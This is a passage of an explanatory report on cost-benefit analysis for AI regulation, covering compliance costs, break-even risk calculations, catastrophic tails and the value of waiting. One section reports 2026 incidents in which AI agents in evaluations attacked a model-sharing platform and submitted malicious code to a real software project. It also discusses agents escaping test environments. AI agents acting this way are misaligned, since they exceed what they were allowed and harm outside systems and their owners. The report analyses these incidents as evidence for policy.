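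Some of his criticisms of the official method are sound. He objects to averaging the three shares of businesses, and he notes that small firms may have to hire consultants at $148 an hour rather than use their own staff at $56. Language models could also be useful if analysts first tested them on old rules, asking only for the extra hours and repeating the question many times. The test would have to use rules whose actual costs were not in the models' training data.

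### Rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53 had no full assessment, so the closest official figure for a frontier AI rule is the federal estimate in Rinehart's comparison. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the most advanced models. It estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At California's hourly rate for software developers, that is about $30,000 a year per company.

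Industry groups said this estimate was far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is tiny for a company that spends billions on computing. For a reporting rule like this, an analyst could get the compliance hours wrong by a factor of 20 without changing the conclusion. It matters much more whether the rule delays a model's release or keeps it off the market, and estimates of compliance hours don't measure that.

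### What earlier rules did to innovation

The best evidence on missing products comes from the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand, they estimated that the long-run loss in consumer surplus from apps was about a third.

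Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing a third of apps does not mean losing a third of their value. The fall in new apps does more damage, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and halving the number of launches also removes some that would have become popular.

The study has limits as a guide to AI rules. It relies heavily on comparing the store before and after May 2018, and other changes around that time, including Google's efforts to clean up the store, may explain some of the exits. It also puts no value on the privacy people gained. And an app can be one person's weekend project, which even a small legal cost is enough to stop, while a frontier model is very expensive to build regardless of what the law requires. The result is probably more relevant to small companies building products on top of AI models than to the developers of frontier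 models.

The GDPR seems to have affected investors too. Frontier Economics cites a 2019 study by Jian Jia and colleagues, who compared venture capital in the EU and the United States. In the short term, funding for EU technology companies fell by a double-digit percentage relative to funding for American ones, and the effect was larger for young companies. That relative drop could overstate the worldwide loss if some of the money moved to America.

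In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied the many extra labour regulations that French companies face once they have 50 employees. They found that companies just below this size were less likely to innovate, and that their innovation rose less when demand for their products grew, apparently because growing would take them over the threshold. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the regulations reduced innovation by 5% to 6%, and welfare by the equivalent of about 2% of consumption. The regulations mostly reduced incremental innovation and had little effect on radical inventions.

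AI laws often reserve some duties for companies above a certain size. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company would be unlikely to stay below that threshold just to avoid publishing a safety framework, since the lost revenue would far exceed the cost of publishing one. A threshold of 50 employees or a few million dollars in revenue is more likely to discourage growth.

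No comparable study could yet measure the effect of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties were not due to apply until August 2026, and the Commission had already proposed to postpone them.

### Do official estimates run high or low?

In their 2000 paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared official forecasts with later evidence for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But for ordinary federal rules, estimates of the cost per factory or per unit of pollution were too low about as often as too high.

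Estimates of total cost were too high largely because officials overestimated how much the rules would change what companies did. Some companies did not comply, and others had already made the required changes. In those cases the rule probably also achieved less than expected, so an analyst who lowers the cost estimate for this reason should lower the benefit estimate too. Companies also found cheaper ways to comply, especially when a rule let them choose their own method.

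Estimates of paperwork have been both too low and too high. Rinehart describes a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. British officials once assumed that one person per company would read the network security regulations, but a later review found this too low. In its estimate for AI, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology therefore assumed ten readers in a medium-sized company and 20 in a large one.

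This record doesn't justify cutting every estimate for an AI rule by a fixed percentage, because most of the evidence comes from older industries and covers only direct costs. An official forecast can overstate compliance costs and still be far too low overall if it leaves out the loss of products like the missing apps. The best approach is to correct each part of the estimate separately and publish the assumed hours and number of firms, so that others can check them a few years later.

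### Trust and legal certainty

Rules can also help the industry they regulate. Customers may buy more AI if they trust it, and companies may invest more once they know what the law requires. British officials included a monetary value for the extra sales in their total, but not for the extra investment.

For their preferred option, they assumed that trust would rise by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They used a study of online shopping to convert this into a 0.24% increase in AI sales. On revenue of £11.2 billion, that is £27 million of extra sales and £2.7 million of extra profit a year. The study measured how perceived risk affected people's intention to shop online, so it is weak evidence about what businesses will spend on AI.

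Frontier Economics also averaged the effects on trust when it should have added them. For an EU-style law, the consultants assumed that bans would raise trust by 0.25 points across the whole market. They assumed that transparency duties would raise it by 0.5 points in the parts of the market they covered, which were 8% for high-risk systems and 39% for other systems that deal with people, and that three other parts of the law would have no effect. Across the whole market, these effects add up to about 0.49 points, but the consultants averaged them over all six parts and got 0.08. With this method, adding a useless requirement to a law reduces the estimated benefit of the useful ones. Adding the effects instead would raise the estimated gain from trust from £57 million to about £340 million, still less than 5% of the option's cost.

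The actual gain may also be small. Experts told the consultants that most people would not know the rules existed, and that transparency duties would lose their effect if they became a box-ticking exercise. Trust might matter more after a serious accident, when customers could abandon AI products in general. An analyst who counts preventing such accidents as a separate benefit should not count the saved sales again under trust.

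Legal certainty could be worth much more. Officials had two forecasts of what British businesses would spend on AI and related labour in 2025, £119 billion in the central case and £139 billion in the optimistic one. They assumed better regulation might close 10–20% of the gap, or £2–4 billion a year. They were right to leave this out of the total, because spending is not a benefit in itself. But if an extra £2 billion of spending produced a net gain of just over 2%, the preferred option would cover its costs even if it prevented no harm.

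The 10–20% figure is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Many businesses told officials that the current rules were unclear, and Meta blamed unpredictable regulation when it cancelled a model's European release. But venture funding fell at first after the GDPR gave Europe a more uniform privacy law. A new law can create uncertainty until regulators and courts explain what it means. Analysts could measure the value of certainty more directly by comparing investment before and after a regulator publishes detailed guidance on a law that has not changed.

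## Valuing harms that may never happen

A safety rule starts to cost money as soon as it takes effect. Its main benefit is that something bad becomes less likely, and if the rule works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. Analysts value that benefit with one multiplication:

annual benefit = fall in the annual probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose outside testing of frontier models lowers the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 0.8%. The tests would then save an average of 20 lives a year. American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, the benefit is at least $200 million a year, not counting any property damage the tests prevent.

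If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. The figure is less reliable for large risks. At the same rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

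### Break-even analysis

For most AI harms, nobody knows the probability or how far a rule would reduce it. Break-even analysis starts from the cost instead, and works out how much the rule would have to achieve:

required fall in annual probability = annual cost of the rule ÷ loss if the harm happens

A rule that costs $500 million a year, set against a possible loss of $1 trillion, must cut the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points. That means preventing one such disaster every 2,000 years on average. (At $10 million a life, $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.) Here is the required fall, in percentage points, for other costs and losses:

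| Annual cost of the rule | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| $500 million | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| $5 billion | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The annual cost has to include delay and missing products as well as compliance, or the required fall will look too easy to achieve.

Whether a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is large depends on the risk without the rule. If that risk is 1% a year, the rule has to remove a twentieth of it to cover its cost. If it is 0.1%, the rule has to remove half. If it is below 0.05%, even a rule that eliminated the risk would not cover its cost.

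An analyst can split the fall in risk into parts and look for evidence on each. Suppose the annual risk is 0.5%, 60% of it comes from models that the rule covers, the tests catch 40% of dangerous models, and half of those catches lead to a fix that works. The rule then lowers the annual risk by 0.06 percentage points, so it just passes. But if developers would have made half of those fixes anyway, the rule lowers the risk by only 0.03 points and fails.

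Researchers can investigate most of these numbers. They could secretly give some models a dangerous ability and count how often the testing laboratory finds it. Market data would show how much AI use the rule doesn't cover, such as the use of foreign models that anyone can download. Records of earlier tests would show what developers did after a bad result. The annual risk of a disaster is much harder to estimate, but researchers can use the other numbers to calculate how high it must be for the rule to break even. People can debate whether the risk is that high more usefully than whether AI is dangerous. In the example, the rule removes 12% of the risk, or 6% after allowing for what developers would do anyway, so it breaks even if the risk is at least 0.8% a year, or about one disaster every 120 years.

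American agencies have used the method for other risks. The Food and Drug Administration calculated how much illness a 2015 food safety rule would have to prevent, according to Dobkin's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The agency had an advantage over anyone assessing frontier AI because foodborne illness happens every year and health officials count it.

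Many agencies do not calculate even a break-even figure. Dobkin reports that agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 36.7% of the 30 major American rules reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer money. Benefits seem to be quantified less often than costs. In a study of education rules, 71% of the analyses put a dollar value on costs but only 4% put one on benefits. American courts don't accept uncertainty as an excuse for failing to quantify. When the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that it could not reliably estimate the cost of a rule on mutual funds, a federal appeals court ruled that it still had to do so as best it could.

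Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis for AI. They think standard cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential". They also suggest developing a standard measure of regulatory risk, an idea borrowed from environmental regulation. This would make it easier to compare break-even figures when one assessment assumes a loss of $10 billion and another assumes $100 trillion.

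### When the worst cases dominate the sum

A break-even calculation uses one size of loss, but an AI accident could cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. An analyst who tries to include every size may find that the total depends almost entirely on the largest ones. In this invented example, a $1 billion loss has a 10% chance each year. In one version, each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 20 times rarer, and in the other, only five times rarer:

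| Loss | Expected annual loss if 20 times rarer | Expected annual loss if 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $25 million | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| $10 trillion | $6.25 million | $1.6 billion |

The total of the middle column stays just under $200 million however many rows the analyst adds. The right-hand column adds up to $3.1 billion, more than half of it from the last row. One more row would double that total, so the answer depends on where the analyst stops.

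In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this could happen with climate change. He called a distribution "fat-tailed" if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, and he thought such distributions were hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger. With only a few decades of data, an analyst has to allow that the true range of outcomes may be much wider than anything seen so far.

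Weitzman combined this with the fact that money matters more to people who have little. In his model, as catastrophes become more severe and push consumption towards zero, the value of each remaining dollar rises faster than the probability of such a catastrophe falls. The amount people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption then grows without limit. He called this the "dismal theorem".

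An analyst can make the result finite by assuming a worst case, but the result then depends on which worst case they choose. In one of Weitzman's examples, it would be worth giving up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with a thousandth of their consumption. If the catastrophe left them with a hundredth instead, the figure would be 33%, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between these two assumptions.

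William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. No society spends this much to avoid such small risks, and doing so would be hard to defend.

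The other assumption concerns how quickly worse disasters become rarer. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, the sum grows without limit only if people are very averse to losses. The standard measure of this aversion is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, the multiplier that Britain's discount-rate review set at 1.25. Given the pattern in Nordhaus's data, the multiplier would have to be at least 3.4, and perhaps above 5, for the sum to grow without limit. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" for the theorem.

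That is reassuring about ordinary economic disasters, but less so about AI. His data covers national slumps, mostly caused by wars and commodity prices, when other countries could still trade and send aid. We can't use it to estimate the frequency of a kind of disaster that has never hit the whole world at once.

Weitzman did not think the theorem applied equally to every possible catastrophe. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of them, but considered climate change more worrying than the others. Asteroids seemed less of a problem because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. Genetically modified crops seemed less dangerous because countless mutations had already occurred in nature, and artificial genes were unlikely to outcompete the ones that survived. Neither reason applies to advanced AI, so by these criteria it looks more like climate change. But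 Weitzman could draw on 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and there is no equivalent body of research for AI.

Nordhaus's most useful point for regulators is that the dismal theorem leaves out policy. If no rule could stop the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between rules, however bad they are. He also describes how an engineer can work out the best building rule for earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. If the best rule stops changing, the engineer can ignore rarer earthquakes. An analyst could do the same for an AI rule and publish the results at each cut-off.

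### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

So far the harm has stood alone, but the same AI systems might bring both the harm and enormous benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for much faster growth. In his main model, society can stay as it is, with growth of 2% a year, or adopt an AI that raises growth to 10% but may immediately kill everyone. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

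| Multiplier for how quickly extra money loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if the multiplier is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the multiplier is 2. With a multiplier of 2, rich people gain so little from becoming richer that even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

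An official could change the conclusion substantially by choosing a different multiplier. Putting the British review's 1.25 into Jones's formula, with everything else the same, gives an acceptable risk of about 17%. That is more than three times the result for a multiplier of 2, which many economists also consider reasonable.

In a simpler model, AI carries a risk of extinction every year that society uses it. With a multiplier of 1 and an annual risk of 1%, it is best to keep using AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With an annual risk of 2%, it is best to stop immediately. Jones says he made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off, so neither result is a forecast.

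He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would accept less risk than his table suggests.

These models are a poor basis for judging a safety rule because they compare adopting a dangerous AI with not adopting it. Most proposed rules would give people the same AI somewhat later or in a safer form. Even if a 3% risk is worth taking for 10% growth, reducing that risk to 2% is still worth paying for. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the analysis to include growth from sources other than advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

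### How much should a country spend on reducing the risk?

Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and considers how much to spend on making it safer. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, and the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to eliminate it could be reasonable. This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no special weight to the far future.

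Jones then builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. His main case has these assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years.
- Half of that risk is removable.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

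The 15.8% figure fails a simple check. Spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of spending with one year's consumption, which makes safety look as if it costs a tenth of what it does. With this corrected and the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the extinction risk over the decade is above about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulation averages contain the same error, and correcting it would reduce the best amount to zero in far more than a third of the runs.

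Some evidence supports assuming a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the researchers were not asked specifically about the next ten years, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting unprecedented events.

The correction does not count against cheap safety rules either. The model assumes that spending the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $290 billion in the United States, would eliminate less than 1% of the removable risk. A good testing rule could plausibly do better for much less money. Whether a particular rule would do so has to be assessed separately, because it can't be determined from an economy-wide model.

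### Can an imagined loss justify any rule?

If an AI disaster killed all 340 million Americans, the loss at $10 million a life would be $3.4 quadrillion. A rule costing $500 million a year would break even if it reduced the annual risk by about one in 7 million. No experiment could distinguish an effect that small from no effect. Critics of catastrophic-risk arguments can fairly object that almost any rule would pass this test.

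But an opponent of the rule could equally claim that it has a one-in-7-million chance each year of preventing AI from discovering a treatment that would save just as many lives. The two claims cancel out. A method that counts imagined harms and benefits can be used to justify or block any rule.

In Jones's growth model, with a multiplier of 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. An opponent therefore can't block a rule just by forecasting much higher GDP, but the promise of much longer lives could still outweigh a substantial risk.

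Ignoring all unlikely harms would be a mistake. Weitzman complains that economists often treat small, imprecise probabilities as if they were exactly zero, which is itself a guess. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked for American guidance to cover catastrophic and existential risks clearly, even very unlikely ones, and to offer more help with uncertainty about the models analysts use. They were commenting on the revision of Circular A-4 that the Trump administration later withdrew.

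An assessment that includes extreme harms should explain how they would happen and give a source for their probability, just as it should for extreme growth scenarios. The source is usually harder to supply than the explanation. If a rule passes only because of outcomes rarer than one in a million, the assessment should state this clearly and leave the minister to decide how much caution is appropriate.

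### Where the probabilities could come from

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better estimates of these harms. It points out that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. A new drug might damage the liver, for example, and doctors can recognize liver damage and count the cases. With frontier AI, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, and people tend to imagine only disasters like those they have already seen.

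Under the proposal, one group would write detailed stories about possible AI disasters, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the probability and cost of each one. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process as technology changed. In its simplest form, the arithmetic is the same as for car insurance:

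expected annual loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

If underwriters gave a scenario a 0.2% annual chance and a cost of $50 billion, it would add $100 million to the expected annual loss. A rule that halved the chance would be worth $50 million a year for that scenario alone.

The idea has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government describes imaginary attacks to insurers and asks what they would have to pay. One exercise involved a car bomb in Atlanta and specified the street corner, the time, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium. Insurers then estimated the property damage, business interruption and claims from injured workers.

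However, that exercise estimates the cost of an attack, not its likelihood. Underwriters are used to estimating damage to buildings, but they have no special knowledge of how often an AI system might help someone make a weapon. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help with this. It would also be worth testing the underwriters on smaller AI incidents that happen often enough to check their forecasts.

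### What the incidents of 2026 show about frequency

Analysts can now learn from some AI incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported no resulting harm.

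These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can attack outside systems without anyone asking them to, a possibility that an analyst might previously have treated as speculation. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents do this. The 700 agents were communicating with each other, so they count as one event rather than 700. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble. The institute ran its test with cyber safeguards turned off, so an analyst can't apply the result directly to the products people use.

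Even a perfect count of incidents would leave their true rate uncertain. If exactly one incident of some kind happens in a year, the true rate could reasonably be anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from incident counts requires another assumption, about how much rarer losses become as they grow. Suppose AI causes one $10 million loss a year. If losses ten times larger are five times rarer, the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is about 0.03% a year. If they are 20 times rarer, the chance is about 0.00003%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though the incident count is the same.

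The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. It would take about 6,000 years without a $1 trillion disaster to rule out an annual risk of 0.05% with 95% confidence. Analysts will learn more from smaller events that could lead to a disaster, such as how often agents escape a test environment, how quickly somebody notices, and whether shutting them down works. If developers reported these figures along with the total number of agent runs, analysts could replace some of their guesses with measured rates.

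## Calculating the value of waiting

A government that expects better evidence about AI may benefit from postponing a decision. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis tends to leave out this benefit because it compares acting now with never acting, and doesn't consider acting next year with more knowledge. Option value is the extra value of a choice that lets the government change course once it knows more. The same calculation can support delaying an AI system or delaying a rule on AI, depending on which would be harder to undo.

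### Where the idea comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how to decide whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. A country that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't get the old forest back after clearing it. Preserving the forest therefore gives the country time to learn more about its value, a benefit that a comparison of averages leaves out. Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year and called this the "irreversibility effect".

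Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to build a factory they could not resell. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that the usual rule, to invest if benefits exceed costs, ignores the value of waiting, which can be large. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that invests gives up its chance to decide later, and should count that loss as a cost.

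Delay has option value only if three things are true:

- At least one of the choices is impossible, or very expensive, to undo.
- Useful information will arrive.
- Whoever is deciding can still respond when it does.

Delaying a decision gains nothing if no further information could resolve the uncertainty, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites a similar warning from earlier research that a plan to decide in stages counts as an option only if somebody has a credible right to act later, the possible loss is limited, and the later decision is a real one.

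British copyright policy shows that waiting is not always enough. Ministers may learn something from foreign court cases if they wait another year, but they will still lack the evidence they need most unless they also collect the private terms of licensing deals.

### A two-period example

In this invented example, an AI system could be used for two periods. It has an 80% chance of being good, with a benefit of 100 per period, and a 20% chance of being bad, with a harm of 300 per period. Everyone learns which it is after the first period. There is no discounting, which keeps the arithmetic short.

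| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy for good | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 | 40 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the system is good | 0 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 80 |
| Deploy, with the power to withdraw | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 | 20 |

Waiting is worth 80, twice as much as deploying permanently, because it gives up 20 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 60 in the second. A conventional assessment would still lead to approval, because it would compare the 40 from deploying permanently only with the zero from never deploying. A positive net benefit is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible step. With these payoffs, deploying permanently passes the conventional test if the chance of a bad system is below 25%, but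 it beats waiting only if that chance is below about 14%.

The best choice is to deploy the system with the power to withdraw it, because people can use it while the government learns. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment. For such an investment, an investor needs to compare only current gains and current costs.

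Few withdrawals are that clean. If withdrawing a bad system prevents only part of its second-period harm, the sum becomes:

value of deploying = 40 + 60 × share of the harm that withdrawal prevents

Deploying with the power to withdraw is worth more than the 80 from waiting only if withdrawal prevents more than two-thirds of the harm in the second period. A developer that runs a model on its own servers might manage that by switching it off, but one that has published the model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, probably could not. Withdrawal also can't prevent harm in the first period. If a bad system did harm of 500 a period instead of 300, deploying with a perfect power to withdraw would be worth 60, and waiting would be better.

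Waiting without learning anything is the worst of the four choices, because it wastes a period and leaves the government facing the same gamble. In practice, evidence is usually informative but not conclusive. If tests during the first period would expose half of all bad systems and never flag a good one, waiting would be worth 50. Waiting beats deploying permanently as long as the tests expose more than a third of bad systems. Anyone who proposes a pause should say what evidence will arrive during it and how likely that evidence is to reveal a problem.

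Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average outcome stays the same. If a good system brought 200 a period and a bad one cost 700, deploying permanently would still be worth 40, but waiting would be worth 160.

The example assumes that we learn the truth whether or not anyone uses the system. In practice, we may learn different things from using it than from waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning.

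### Two definitions of option value

Environmental economists and investment theorists attach different numbers to the example, as Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, usually called quasi-option value, measures what learning is worth to someone who is going to wait:

quasi-option value = waiting with learning − waiting without learning = 80 − 20 = 60

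Dixit and Pindyck's version measures how much better the decision-maker does by being able to wait at all:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = best choice if waiting is possible − best choice if it is now or never = 80 − 40 = 40

Mensink and Requate, in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected an earlier claim that the two option values were the same. They split Dixit and Pindyck's figure into the value of learning, which is 60 here, and the effect of postponement alone, which is 20 − 40 = −20.

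The difference matters when a government decides how much to spend on evidence. Suppose it must choose between deploying a system permanently and waiting, and learning the truth requires a monitoring programme that costs 50. If the law already keeps the system off the market for the first period, the programme is worth buying, because waiting yields 30 with it and 20 without it. A government that is free to deploy immediately should do so without the programme, because that yields 40.

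Either figure is easy to misuse. If a bad system costs 250 a period, deploying permanently is worth 60 and waiting is worth 80. But the quasi-option value is 50 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 20, so an analyst who compared either with the 60 would wrongly deploy. Traeger shows that the value of being able to deploy later even without learning must be added to the quasi-option value before the comparison. Here that adds 30, for a total of 80. The Dixit–Pindyck value doesn't need to be compared with the 60, because the government should wait whenever it is above zero.

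The terminology is also inconsistent. The OECD uses the name quasi-option value for a formula that gives the same number as Dixit and Pindyck's. It is safer to report the full value of each choice, as the table does, and leave out the label. An analyst should not list option value as a separate benefit, like cleaner air or saved time, because it comes from making the decision in a better order.

### Irreversibility on both sides

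In the example, only the AI system could do lasting damage. But rules can also be hard to undo, which favours postponing them. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how these two kinds of irreversibility work against each other. In the paper's example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents pollution damage worth $2.5 billion, so a conventional assessment would favour adopting it now. In ten years the government will know whether the damage per ton is 50% higher or 50% lower than expected.

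If none of the $2 billion is recoverable, waiting is better by $87 million. If cancelling the policy would recover 90% of the money, adopting it now is better by $98 million. The two choices are equally good when about three-quarters of the cost is recoverable. The case for acting now is also stronger when pollution lasts longer. When Pindyck halves the rate at which it disappears, from 2% a year to 1%, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million even though none of the cost is recoverable.

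For an AI rule, the timing of the cost therefore matters as well as its size. A developer that pays an outside laboratory £5 million a year can stop paying when the rule ends, but one that has to build its own £50 million testing centre can't get all of that money back. Trying the rule early is easier to justify when the cost is an annual fee.

Political inflexibility, as well as unrecoverable spending, can make a policy hard to reverse. Sims counts both in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, and reports that the economic side of the balance is often larger than the irreversible environmental damage. That result comes from environmental policy, and nobody has established whether it holds for AI.

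*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and suggests two useful tests. One is whether an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and the other is whether they could reverse it by trying. Here is how some possible mistakes with AI compare:

| Mistake | Would it fade? | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
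| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Slowly, as defences improve | No, because anyone may have kept a copy |
| Letting AI replace illustrators who were worth keeping | Partly, as they find other work | A later rule could restore some demand, but not every lost career |
| Passing an unnecessary rule | Only if it has an end date | Yes, if the legislature finds the time |
| Driving a developer abroad | Not by itself | A product could return in weeks, but a research team might never come back |

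An analyst can put the two sides on the same scale by estimating what each mistake would cost before somebody fixed it:

cost of a mistake = loss per month × months until reversal + lasting damage

Suppose a harmful AI service costs the public £10 million a month, officials take six months to stop it, and it leaves lasting damage of £40 million. The mistake of allowing it costs £100 million. An unnecessary rule that costs only £3 million a month would cost more in total, £180 million, if the legislature took five years to repeal it. If people could download the harmful AI system and keep using it for five years, the harm would come to £640 million. The analyst then multiplies each figure by the probability of that mistake. The months until reversal are often the easiest part to research, because there are records of how long legislatures take to repeal laws and how long regulators take to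 remove products from sale.

### The case for holding back

Will Rinehart, who asked language models to estimate compliance hours, has also applied option theory to legislators. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that waiting is often the best response when technology changes faster than the law and the gap widens, a common worry known as the "pacing problem". He says regulators have a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. Waiting here means letting AI go ahead without new rules, the opposite of what it meant in the two-period example.

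He thinks the public would still have some protection. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and officials can also use consumer protection and product recall powers.

He argues convincingly that a bad law is hard to undo. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a badly designed federal statute could last for a long time. But this also weakens the case for waiting, because Congress may not act when the information arrives. If Congress has only a one-in-four chance of passing a law after learning of a serious danger, the option to legislate later is worth a quarter of what it would be if Congress were certain to act. Agencies can respond faster, but only to problems that existing law covers.

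Rinehart also assumes that waiting will reveal the problems. That seems right for harms with visible victims, such as job applicants who can take a discriminatory employer to court. Waiting is less likely to reveal dangerous abilities that a developer finds in its own tests and has no duty to report. On existential risks, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention". But detection helps only if somebody can still stop the danger, which may not be possible once a model's weights are public.

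Some of the information has arrived since Rinehart wrote, including the two attacks by AI agents in July 2026. These incidents don't prove that a new statute is necessary, but Rinehart doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Without that standard, it is hard to tell an argument for waiting from an argument for never regulating.

### The case for building powers now

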